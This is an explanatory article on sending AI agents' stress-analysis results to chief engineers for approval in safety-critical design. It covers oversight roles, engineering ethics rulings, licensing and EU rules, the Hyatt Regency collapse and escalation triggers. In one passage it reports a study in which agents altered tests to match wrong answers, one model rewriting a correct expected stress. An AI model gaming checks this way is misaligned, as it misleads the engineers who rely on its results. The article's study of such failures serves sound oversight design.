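# Sending AI Outputs to a Chief Engineer for Approval in Safety-Critical Engineering

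## What it means to send an AI's work to a chief engineer

In engineering firms that use artificial intelligence, escalation means holding an AI output until a named person with the authority to approve, change or reject it has decided. Firms use escalation for work whose failure could injure people, such as aircraft structures, bridges and nuclear plants. The most senior of these named people is the chief engineer, who has final technical authority over a product or project, though titles differ between industries. A trigger is a rule for deciding whether to escalate an output.

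Suppose a firm uses an AI agent, a language model that runs software tools in a loop until it finishes a task, to produce 400 stress-analysis results a week. One result is for a bracket that holds a wing flap. The agent reads the drawing and load table and builds a finite element model, which divides the part into thousands of small pieces so that a computer can calculate the stress in each. It runs the model in the firm's usual analysis software and writes a four-page report. The calculated peak stress is 180 megapascals, and the allowable stress for the material is 270. The margin of safety is the allowable stress divided by the calculated stress, minus one, which gives 0.5. Any margin above zero passes.

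The bracket is on the firm's list of parts whose failure could injure someone, which triggers a hold in the firm's release system. Nobody can order metal based on the result or use it in a later calculation until the stress engineer named on the hold has decided whether to approve it. She compares the load table with the model and finds that the agent has applied a side load in the wrong direction. The main load alone produces a stress of 240 megapascals. The agent's model subtracts 60 for the side load, which will add 60 in service. The real peak is therefore 300 megapascals, which gives a margin of minus 0.1, so the bracket is too weak.

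She rejects the result and records why. The agent or a colleague runs the analysis again, and the new result goes into the same hold. If the load table had been ambiguous, she could have passed the question up to the chief engineer. If she had approved the first version, the lock would have come off and the bracket would have gone to manufacture with her signature, which carries legal weight in many places.

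### The chief engineer, and who checked the work before AI

According to *Strategic Priorities*, a page from NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer, the head of the agency formally delegates technical authority to the Chief Engineer, from whom it passes to the directors of NASA's centers and then to selected individuals. These people give an independent view of a project and approve any waiver of the technical requirements in their charge. The project manager still runs the project and is responsible for its safe conduct and outcome, and NASA deliberately keeps the two lines of authority separate. *Leveraging Independent Management and Chief Engineer Hierarchy* (Barley and Newhouse, 2012) adds that a chief engineer with several missions must constantly balance depth on one against breadth across the rest.

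Other chief engineers have less power. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which teaches lean management, describes the job as "responsibility without authority". A chief engineer in that position can argue against a bad result but may be unable to stop it. So a firm that plans to escalate AI outputs to a chief engineer needs to state in writing that this person can reject them.

Long before AI, safety-critical industries had different people prepare, check and approve work. Aviation has the most elaborate version. Under *21.A.231 Scope*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules and guidance for design organisations, engineers prepare data to show that a design meets the requirements. A compliance verification engineer, who must not have created those data, checks and signs them. An airworthiness office then confirms that the set of documents is complete and signs it for release. Finally,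 the head of the design organisation signs a declaration of compliance. A separate monitoring function audits whether the organisation follows the rules and whether its system is adequate.

*Design Control*, by Lara, Tifft and colleagues, reprints the American rule for nuclear plants for federal inspectors. Under this rule, someone other than the original designer must verify the design, though both may work for the same organisation. The verifier can use a design review, an alternate or simplified calculation, or a test. The rule covers stress analysis, among other work. The procedure at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) specifies that this is a technical verification and "not simply a drafting check". NASA's slides *Technical Authority Process* give the underlying principle that an individual "cannot grade his or her own work".

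The last signature in the aviation sequence covers less than people might assume. According to EASA, the head of design signs to confirm that people followed the procedures in the organisation's handbook. Nobody expects the head of design to recalculate the stress in a bracket, because someone else has already done so. An AI agent can prepare the work under this arrangement, provided that someone still checks it. But if a firm sends the agent's result straight to an approver, the approver is the first person to look at it and may still assume a colleague has checked it.

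### What changes when an agent prepares the work

The most obvious change is that the chief engineer has more work to check. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) describes the engineer's manual translation of a design into a finite element model as a critical bottleneck, and agents can now do much of that translation from a plain-language description. Industry has begun to try this on real products. In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) had an agent prepare the loads for a jet-engine structure at GKN Aerospace, while verified tools (conventional software, validated for its task, that gives the same result for the same input) did the calculations. But this does not make the engineer any faster at reading the work, so checking becomes the bottleneck.

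A chief engineer checking an AI's work also loses some warning signs. A junior engineer who is out of their depth often leaves signs of it, such as an unlabelled plot, a missing unit or a nervous question, and an experienced checker learns to use them. An agent's report looks the same whether it covers the right bracket or the wrong one. An article on testing in *INSIGHT* (2026), the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), describes the danger as evidence that is "structurally complete but epistemically thin".

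*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on writing code for 17 finite element tasks. The strongest, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 87.1% of its attempts without being able to run its code. Six other models could run, test and revise their code before submitting it, and 249 of their finished submissions were still wrong. In 28.5% of these, the agent had built the same mistake into its tests as into its code, so the tests could not expose it. In 12% of the 249, a group that overlaps with the first, the agent had changed the test, or its reading of the test, to fit the wrong answer. Kimi K3, for example, replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own incorrect output, after which everything passed.

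Language models did most of the sorting into those categories, and the tasks involved writing analysis code, whereas the bracket needed only an established program. The percentages will not carry over to a working stress office, but the mechanism probably will, so the reviewer should give little weight to a statement in the agent's report that all checks passed.

The errors also differ from those of a junior engineer, though this is easy to exaggerate. People get load directions wrong too, so "peculiar" seems too strong when *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) lists misread parameters, such as confusing span with total length or mistaking the direction of a load, as a failure peculiar to language models. Other failures do look foreign. In *VFEAgent* (2026), 45% of the failures fell into a class where the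 language model treated an analysis script as a description and did not account for the need to run it. Frequently, it defined the whole analysis model correctly but never submitted the job. That mistake is harmless because no result comes out, unlike the reversed side load, which is dangerous because it produces a believable result.

The oddest difference between an AI agent and a junior engineer is the agent's inconsistency. In tests by Hamdi and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, working in a simple agent setup, had a 96.5% chance of getting a task right at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of getting it right all three times. A supervisor who has watched a junior engineer do the same calculation correctly four times can reasonably relax about the fifth, but doing so with an agent is much less safe.

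### Approving, supervising and auditing

People can oversee an AI system at different moments, which the usual vocabulary doesn't clearly distinguish. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses "human-in-the-loop" for a person who approves each decision before anyone acts on it, and "human-on-the-loop" for a person who monitors the system in real time. A supervisor on the loop would typically watch the agent work through its queue, ready to stop it. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, adds "after-the-loop" for review after the operation. In the invented firm, an auditor would do this by picking twenty of last month's results and reworking them.

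In practice, these roles differ in whether they can stop a wrong bracket from being released. An approver can, because nothing proceeds until the approver decides. A supervisor can only do so by noticing the error in time. An auditor finds the error after the metal has been cut, which helps with the next bracket and may prompt a recall of this one. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls the period before an output takes effect the "critical window" for this reason.

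Escalation is approval before release, but only for the outputs that the triggers select. *Principles into Practice* says that people who talk about a human "in the loop" seldom define which loop they mean, and escalation is a good example of this problem. A human is in the loop for the flap bracket. But the invented firm escalates only 100 of its 400 weekly results, and the other 300 have no human in the loop, only whatever other supervision and auditing the firm has set up. If a manager tells a customer that "an engineer approves the AI's work," that is true for only a quarter of the results.

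Mixed arrangements like this are normal. Jimmie McEver, writing in the same issue of INCOSE's magazine, rejects the choice between a human in the loop and full autonomy. He describes a maintenance system in which a person usually monitors the AI's recommendations but must actively approve them when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. McEver wants organisations to design that switch explicitly and rehearse it. Leaving the switch to the AI system calls for caution because, according to the EDPS, a system that registers high uncertainty may still carry on unless somebody has built in a way to hand over to a person.

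All of these arrangements count as human oversight under the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which was written after a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Neither having a reviewer nor keeping a complete file of signatures is enough to make it effective.

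Gaube and colleagues describe effectiveness at three levels, each more demanding than the last:

- **Handover:** a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The agent cannot build a model of some awkward casting, and an engineer does the analysis by hand.
- **Error detection:** a person recognises that an output is wrong and decides whether to override it. The stress engineer did this with the bracket.
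- **Synergy:** the person and the AI system together perform better than either would alone. For this the reviewer must catch the wrong results and also leave the right ones alone, since an engineer who "corrects" a sound analysis adds a risk of their own.

Handover is the easiest to arrange because a failed analysis is usually obvious. Escalation is mainly for error detection, where the output looks finished and the reviewer has to find the fault. Firms often talk as if they had synergy, but showing it requires evidence about the correct results as well as the wrong ones.

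Under the framework, a reviewer also needs access to the relevant information, and has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer then needs the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. Without the load table or the power to hold up production, the engineer in the example would still have her name on the approval. Gaube and colleagues warn about this illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on engineering design, so applying it here extends it, though the parts fit fairly well.

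### How a wrong result gets out

Suppose 8 of the 400 weekly results contain a safety-relevant error. This number is invented, like every figure for this firm, and a real firm would not know how many of its results were wrong. The triggers escalate 100 results, including 6 of the 8 wrong ones. Their coverage is the share of wrong results they escalate, which here is 75%.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
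|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated to an engineer | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Released without review | 2 | 298 | 300 |
| All results in the week | 8 | 392 | 400 |

A released error is a wrong output that passes into use. This happens when the triggers miss it, as they miss two a week here, or when the reviewer approves it. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs reaching a reviewer that the reviewer rejects or corrects. If the engineers find four of the six wrong outputs they review, their detection rate is 67%, and the firm releases four errors that week, two that the triggers missed and two that the engineers approved.

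The distinction matters because the fixes are different. Better reviewers, more time and clearer reports can't help with the two results that never reached a person. Only better triggers can, but triggers that escalate more results also give the same engineers more to read. Reviewers can also err in the other direction. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs reaching them that they reject, and with 94 correct results in every 100, even a modest rate causes a lot of rework and frustration.

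Because of those 94, an engineer who picks up an escalated result will nearly always find that it is fine. This can lead to automation bias, automation complacency or rubber-stamping. Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than the evidence supports, and so following it when it is wrong. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less closely because it has usually been right. Rubber-stamping means approving without a check that could have found an error.

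An engineer who reads the margin of 0.5, sees a tidy stress plot and signs without opening the load table has rubber-stamped the bracket, whether or not the agent got the side load right.

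## What an engineer must do before signing

In the United States and Canada, licensed engineers seal the drawings and calculations for work such as buildings, bridges and water systems. The seal is a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number, and applying it makes the engineer legally responsible for the work. Before sealing the work, the engineer must have had direct control over it, known in licensing as "responsible charge".

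The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is an American association whose Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how engineers should behave. These opinions aren't law. One of them, written decades before AI agents could produce work faster than people could read it, deals with a chief engineer who had too much to check.

### Three opinions on sealing work prepared by others

NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer* (case 86-2) concerns the chief engineer of a large firm. He sealed plans by licensed engineers who had not sealed the plans themselves, and sometimes plans by graduates who had no licence. He found it impossible to check the designs in detail because the firm had so many projects at once, and he thought this was acceptable because he trusted the people he had hired. But he did help set the concept and requirements, review parts of each design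 as it progressed and answer technical questions.

The board thought a chief engineer should do all of those things, but it ruled that this one could not ethically seal plans unless he had prepared them or had checked and reviewed them in detail. NSPE's code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans prepared outside their "direction and control". The board looked up both words in a dictionary and concluded that together they suggested an engineer would have to perform every task in preparing the plans. The code also allows one engineer in a large firm to take responsibility for a whole project if each technical segment is sealed by the qualified engineer who prepared it.

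Many engineers objected that the ruling contradicted the way firms normally worked and would put a significant number of them in breach of the code. The board gave way in case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, which concerned whether an engineer could seal drawings that other people had produced with computer-aided design software. It reasoned that the code must not impose an impossible standard. It now held that the chief engineer in the earlier case could have sealed plans he had not personally prepared if he had checked and reviewed them "in some detail". The board called this a clarification and denied that it was a reversal.

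The objection was about custom. The board offered no evidence that reviewing work in "some" detail catches enough errors, and it did not define the phrase. The new wording probably would not have helped the original chief engineer, who had said that he could not review the designs in detail. The opinion was about drafting software, but its warning about automation complacency still applies. An engineer may be tempted to adopt a computer's solution without preparing it or fully understanding it, because the system has worked before.

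NSPE's Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns generative AI. An environmental engineer who had lost the mentor who reviewed their drafts used AI software on two jobs for the same client. For a report on a groundwater contaminant, the engineer checked the key facts against journal articles and searched for copied phrases. For plans to modify groundwater infrastructure, the engineer used an unfamiliar drafting tool, reviewed the result cursorily and adjusted a few elements to suit the site. The client then found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

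The board did not object to the use of AI in itself. It held that the thorough check had kept the report under the engineer's direction and control, but faulted the engineer for uploading the client's confidential information and omitting technical citations. It found the handling of the plans unethical because the engineer had not maintained responsible charge over the tool and its output. The board said AI-generated technical work needs "at least the same level of scrutiny as human-created work". It compared the tool to an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the tool's output and accept it only after understanding it.

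The board inferred, partly from errors the client found, that the review had been inadequate. A firm can't use that test, because it needs to know whether a review was adequate before anyone finds a mistake. If the AI tool's plans had been correct, the same cursory glance would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Reviewing only the finished work

NSPE expects an engineer in responsible charge to be active in the work from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions personally or through people they supervise. Under its position, an engineer who reviews documents after they are prepared, without any involvement in the design, is not in responsible charge. Washington State's licensing rules have a similar exclusion (Washington Administrative Code 196-25-070).

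In the flap bracket, for example, the mistake was the direction of the side load, which is one line in an input file. An engineer who first sees the bracket in a tidy report has to think to ask which way that load acts, but would already know if they had settled the load cases before the analysis.

NSPE applied the rule in a later case about underground utility lines. A public agency made the engineering decisions, including the repair method for each segment, and hired a firm to draw the plans without giving it the data on the condition of the lines. The firm's engineer was qualified to do the design and had reviewed the drawings, but the board concluded that the engineer could not ethically seal them. It called the general practice "plan-stamping".

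If the invented firm sends its chief engineer only the agent's finished reports, the workflow fails NSPE's test for work that needs a seal, however carefully the chief engineer reads them. For the workflow to pass, an engineer would have to set the load cases, the method and the acceptance limits before the agent starts, and be able to see and change the work while it is under way. This will usually be the stress engineer, with the chief engineer coordinating. That fits the code's arrangement for large projects, except that the agent can't seal the segment it prepared, so a qualified person has to take charge of that segment before it is sealed.

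None of the three opinions settles how much involvement at the start is enough. For example, the chief engineer might write one template for flap brackets and have the agent apply it to fifty parts. That is more involvement than reading finished reports, but it may be less than personally supervising fifty designs.

Not every design office needs an engineer's seal. The Missouri licensing law at issue in the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) exempted manufacturers' full-time employees when their engineering related to the company's own products. A similar exemption could cover an aircraft manufacturer's bracket, which would then rely on aviation's own system of checks and approvals. Even then, the reason for involving an engineer early would apply.

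### Two licensing bodies on AI

Some licensing bodies have written guidance specifically for AI. The North Carolina licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to have responsible charge over every aspect of work that involves AI. They must oversee the work in progress as well as the final product, and give the AI system only data they have verified as accurate and complete. Engineers should not use AI for a project in which they lack established competence. They should keep records of inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tools and validation.

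The most demanding requirement is that the engineer must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer needs this ability but does not have to reproduce every output. Elsewhere the guidelines ask that the engineer be able to understand and replicate the results and, "if necessary", reproduce them. Reproducing all of the invented firm's 100 weekly escalations would be unworkable, since at even four hours each they would take ten engineers a full week. A firm can meet the standard at that volume if it keeps the original inputs and gives each result to someone who knows how to do that type of analysis by conventional means. It would be sensible to have engineers reproduce a few outputs, because it is hard to vouch for their ability if they never use it.

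A check can also miss an error if it starts from the agent's model. If the stress engineer reruns the agent's model of the bracket, the analysis software will return the same wrong stress because the side load is still backwards. If she starts from the drawing and the load table, she can get the load's direction right, add the two stresses by hand, and find the error in a few minutes.

Reproduction doesn't suit some other uses of AI. An agent might search 10,000 layouts for a lighter truss. No engineer could repeat that search by hand, but an engineer could verify that the chosen truss is strong enough. It's unclear whether this would meet North Carolina's requirement, because "the output" could mean the calculation for the final truss or the choice of that truss over the others.

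*Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, requires professionals to independently verify AI-generated designs and calculations "using traditional methods or professional judgment". One example it gives of appropriate use is optimising a structural design with AI, then manually checking the result against codes and standards. The weak point is the phrase "or professional judgment", which an engineer in a hurry could interpret to include simply reading the report. However, for high-risk work, including structural design, the guideline also requires safeguards such as mandatory professional review, manual checks and redundancy.

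PEGNL expects different evidence for different types of tool. A firm that builds its own model must be able to show where the data came from and how it checked them. A firm that uses a commercial language model usually can't see the training data, so it has to show that it chose a reputable vendor, considered the tool's known limitations and documented any sources the tool retrieves information from. It must also compensate with more human review and independent verification. The minimum checks on a tool include testing it on problems with known answers and seeing how sensitive it is to changes in its inputs.

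The regulator also expects members to keep auditable records of the tool and its version, how they used it and how they validated the result. Its complaints committee will consider this kind of evidence when deciding whether a member met professional standards, and members can't blame the software in their defence. Members must tell clients when AI materially influences a deliverable. NSPE's board was more lenient in case 24-2, where it favoured transparency but found no professional or ethical duty to disclose AI use unless the contract requires it.

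Both sets of guidance create a problem for selective escalation. The invented firm releases 300 of its 400 weekly results without review. North Carolina requires responsible charge over all aspects of the work, and PEGNL's verification requirement has no exception for outputs that a trigger didn't flag. If those 300 results feed into documents that an engineer seals, that engineer is responsible for them too. Where these rules apply, the firm can reasonably use a trigger to decide which results get a deeper check or go to a more senior person, but it still needs an engineer in charge of the rest.

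### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design any system the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency known as automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

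Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this approach because awareness is difficult to enforce and a person can know about automation bias and still fall for it. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. They want technical standards that reflect the research and hold both providers and deployers accountable. Their objection applies to a stress office, where a vendor could print a warning about automation bias on every report and the firm could still give its engineer only four minutes to read each one.

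These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

Even then, most AI agents in design offices will probably fall outside Article 14, which applies to high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. Software that decides when a lift should brake could qualify. An agent that calculates the stress in the brake lever is used only during design, so it isn't a component of the lift. The Act also lists individual high-risk uses, including safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure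 such as electricity supply, but operating infrastructure is different from designing it. For aircraft, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to aviation law.

A firm could still come under the Act if it uses AI to score how well engineers review the agent's work. The Act's high-risk list includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so the scoring system might be high-risk even if the agent is not.

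### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals. The collapse shows what can happen when several people approve a change and nobody calculates its effect.

In the original design, long steel rods hung from the roof and passed through the hotel's fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway below it. Each walkway rested on its own nuts on the rods. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway would hang from the beams of the upper one. The upper rods would carry the same weight as before, but the connections between them and the fourth-floor beams would carry twice as much. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles,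 the upper person's grip has to hold twice the weight.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) found that this connection failed under a load equal to only 31% of the capacity the city's building code required. The original arrangement would also have fallen short, at about 60%, but it would have held the people on the walkways that evening.

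The fabricator's detailed drawings showed the new arrangement, and the investigators found review stamps on them from the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals in the licensing case, a technician at the structural engineering firm compared the sizes and materials with the design drawings, then asked Daniel Duncan, the engineer running the project, about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. Duncan replied that the new arrangement was "basically the same" as the old one, but he never reviewed the fourth-floor connection on the fabricator's drawings or pieced its parts together to see what it looked like. The court inferred that he had not made the calculations needed to show that the new design was sound. He and Jack Gillum, the firm's president, whose seal was on the structural drawings, still approved the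 fabricator's drawings.

In a 2021 article for the EJCDC, a committee that publishes standard construction contracts, Kevin O'Beirne adds that the person who checked the drawings had failed the professional licensing exam and did not know how to analyse the change. This would explain why the question went no further, but the claim needs some caution because the same article calls the original design adequate, and the federal investigation found that it was not. Either way, the technician noticed the right thing, and an engineer with the authority to stop the work received the warning and dismissed it without a calculation.

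The firm had another chance to check the walkways when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid for a review of the entire atrium design. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The engineers checked only the roof steel, but reported that they had also checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory.

Missouri's licensing board revoked the certificates of Duncan, Gillum and the firm in January 1986, and the appeals court upheld this two years later. Records from the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing show that Gillum also lost his registration in Alabama and surrendered those in Colorado and Wisconsin. The Missouri revocations were for gross negligence, which the tribunal defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". Gillum was held responsible for Duncan's failures as well as his own, which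 included sealing the structural drawing of the connection without reviewing it or making sure that somebody else had. The court added that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen.

The engineers in the Hyatt Regency case argued that engineers customarily relied on fabricators to design connections like the one that failed. The court rejected this because Missouri law made the engineer responsible whatever the custom was. A chief engineer who relies on an AI agent because everyone else in the industry does could expect a similar ruling under a law like Missouri's. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, by the engineer and lawyer Rechtien (2014), points out that the firm's own procedures called for a detailed check of special connections like this one, and that the court treated the failure to make that check as evidence of negligence. A firm that writes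 an escalation procedure and doesn't follow it may therefore be worse off in court than a firm that never wrote one.

### What an approver must be able to show afterwards

The rules differ from place to place, and not all of them apply to every design office. An engineer who approves the flap bracket and has to defend that decision two years later should be able to show:

- that they were competent in this kind of analysis and had the authority to reject the result;
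- what they decided before the agent started, including the load cases, the method and the acceptance limits, and what they changed along the way;
- which issue of the drawing and load table they used, since the agent's summary of the loads may contain the error;
- the check they made themselves, with its numbers (for the bracket, two stresses and their sum would be enough to justify the rejection);
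- whose work they relied on for anything they did not check, and how they knew that person had really done it;
- every question that a colleague or the agent raised about the result, with the answer and the calculation behind it;
- the version of the AI agent and of the analysis software, the inputs and outputs, and the evidence that both were suitable for the job;
- in North Carolina, that they could have produced the result without AI;
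- exactly which documents their signature covers, because under Missouri's law a seal with no written limit made the engineer responsible for the whole project.

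## Deciding which AI outputs need an engineer

The invented firm has its engineers read 100 of the agent's 400 weekly results. A random 100 would contain two of the eight wrong results on average, but the 100 selected by the firm's triggers contain six. To do better than random selection, a trigger has to use something the firm knows about a result before anyone has checked it, such as how much harm an error could do or how likely an error is.

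### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a result has a probability p of being wrong, and releasing a wrong one causes a loss L. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. An engineer who reviews the result catches an error with probability d, the detection rate, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L. The review therefore saves p × d × L on average. It also costs something, c, which is mostly the engineer's time. Escalation is worthwhile when

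p × d × L > c

or, dividing both sides by d × L, when p is greater than c / (d × L).

Suppose a review costs $150 and has a 0.5 chance of catching an error (both figures are invented). If an error in a cover plate would cost $5,000 in rework, the firm should escalate the result when the chance of error is above $150 / (0.5 × $5,000), or 6%. If an error in the flap bracket would cost $2 million, the threshold drops to 0.015%.

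| Loss if the error gets out | Escalate if the chance of error is above | Error-free outputs in a row needed to show that it is lower |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 6% | about 50 |
| $15,000 | 2% | about 150 |
| $200,000 | 0.15% | about 2,000 |
| $2 million | 0.015% | about 20,000 |

The last column is for a firm that wants to be 95% confident. Eight wrong results in 400 is an average error rate of 2%, so a firm that knows nothing else about a result should escalate it if an error could cost more than $15,000.

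The firm would need 20,000 consecutive correct outputs before it could release flap brackets without review. The agent takes fifty weeks to produce that many outputs, and an engineer would have to check each one thoroughly. A new version of the model would restart the count. No firm in this position can show that the error probability p is low enough, so it has to escalate severe cases however confident the AI is.

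The formula ignores the cost of false rejections and requires someone to put a price on injuries. It also doubles the threshold when d halves, so a firm with careless reviewers appears to have a reason to escalate less. The arithmetic is right, because a review is worth less when it finds fewer errors. But for a part that could kill someone, the firm should fix its review process rather than escalate less.

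The formula extends the reject option, an old idea in machine learning that lets a model decline to answer. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace it to two papers by C.-K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. In Chow's rule, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining. The model estimates the probability of each possible answer and picks the most likely one, but declines if the chance that it is wrong, one minus its probability, is more than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the model answers only if that probability is above 80%, and 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Setting d and L to 1 in the firm's formula gives Chow's rule.

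Chow's rule gives the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections if the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer the best when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Estimating probabilities is also the main difficulty for the stress office, which can estimate L from what the part does and c from timesheets but cannot observe p directly.

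### Sending the output to someone who can check it

Chow's rule applies the same penalty every time the model declines to answer, as if whoever takes over were equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result "learning to defer". In their example, a model that looks for melanoma is poor at recognising a type without pigment. Under the reject option, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient may be better off with the model's uncertain answer. They therefore train the model on the combined accuracy of the model and doctor, so that it learns to hand over the cases where the doctor is likely to do better.

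*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the ideal rule for when all mistakes are equally bad. The model should defer if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the particular case. If the model is 70% sure of its best answer, it should defer to an expert who gets such cases right 90% of the time, but use its own answer if the expert is right only 60% of the time.

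In the firm's formula, d therefore depends on who gets the result. An engineer who has only done static stress analysis may have a detection rate near zero on a simulation that couples heat, flow and stress. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) calls a simulation a "false summit" if it looks correct to someone with the operator's level of knowledge but contains errors that a person who knew more would see. If such a simulation goes to an engineer without the relevant expertise, their signature adds very little safety.

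The rest of the method transfers less well. The melanoma model keeps a case because somebody has to make a diagnosis, but if neither the agent nor the reviewer is reliable on an aircraft part, the firm can find another reviewer, test the part or simplify the design. Learning to defer also needs many examples with both the right answer and the expert's answer, and a stress office has few confirmed errors. The doctor in the example makes a fresh decision, whereas an engineer reviewing an escalated result usually sees the agent's answer first, which may lower her detection rate.

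### Severity and novelty

A severity trigger, like the parts list that held the flap bracket, escalates a result based on how serious the consequences would be if it were wrong. It doesn't require an estimate of p, so it still works when the agent makes a confident mistake on a routine job.

A trigger based on a severity list misses errors that start in harmless parts, because these lists usually go by part and engineers reuse numbers between parts. If the agent gets the air load on an unlisted fairing wrong, the trigger won't send that calculation to an engineer, even if someone later uses the load to size the hinge behind it. Outputs can also bypass the trigger by accident. A designer might give a bracket a new part number without anyone updating the list, or the agent might save its load calculation in a separate file with no part number. A change can also look too small to matter, as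 the change from one rod to two did at the Hyatt Regency. The firm can close some of these gaps by requiring approval for any result that feeds into a listed part and by treating parts with no severity rating as severe.

A novelty trigger compares each job with the cases on which the firm has validated the agent, perhaps by material, type of part, range of loads, kind of analysis and software version. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novelty rejection from ambiguity rejection. A case is novel when the model has had few or no similar examples, as with the firm's first titanium casting. A case is ambiguous when more than one answer fits, for instance because a load table doesn't state which direction is positive.

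A novelty trigger would have missed the wrong flap bracket, which was an ordinary bracket in an ordinary alloy. The agent had got a sign wrong. A novelty trigger also needs the right measure of distance, because a large departure isn't always more dangerous than a small one. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes a simulation whose user asked for a time step of 2 femtoseconds. A step of 1 does no harm, and a step of 10 crashes the simulation, which everyone notices. With a step of 3, the simulation finishes and produces plausible data with the wrong thermodynamics. A trigger that allowed small changes to the time step could let the 3-femtosecond run through without review.

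Gradual drift can accidentally defeat a novelty trigger. Suppose a firm validated the agent on brackets 6 millimetres thick and adds each approved bracket to its reference set. The next bracket is 5.5 millimetres thick, then 5, then 4.5. Each is close enough to the one before that it doesn't look new, but the last is well outside anything the firm has validated. The firm should add only validated cases to the reference set, and when the model is updated, the firm should treat every job as new until it has repeated the validation.

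### Disagreement with a second method

The firm could also have a small verified tool read the load table and estimate the bracket's stress from a standard beam formula. The tool would add the two stresses and get 300 megapascals, and the difference from the 180 in the agent's report would trigger a hold. This check catches ordinary-looking mistakes that a novelty trigger would miss, and it takes almost no computing time per result.

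The source of the second method's inputs matters more than the method's sophistication. If the beam formula used the loads in the agent's model, it would also subtract the side load, and both methods would give 180. Simple formulas are inaccurate for complicated shapes, so a firm may have to allow a 30% difference before a casting triggers a hold, and a 25% error would then get through.

A second AI model may be an unreliable substitute for a formula because models can agree for bad reasons. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models predicted whether attempts at 100 programming tasks would succeed. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When told to look for bugs in the finished work, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions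 were right.

A second model does better if its job is to test the work. In an exploratory trial, Hamdi and colleagues gave the coding and the testing of their finite element tasks to separate agents. The chance of three correct attempts in a row rose to 88.8%, while no model working without a separate tester got above 78.8%. They also found that being good at writing analysis code didn't mean a model was good at testing it. The best coder wrote tests that accepted correct code and rejected faulty code only 49.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the best tester. So a firm shouldn't assume that its strongest analysis agent is also its best tester.

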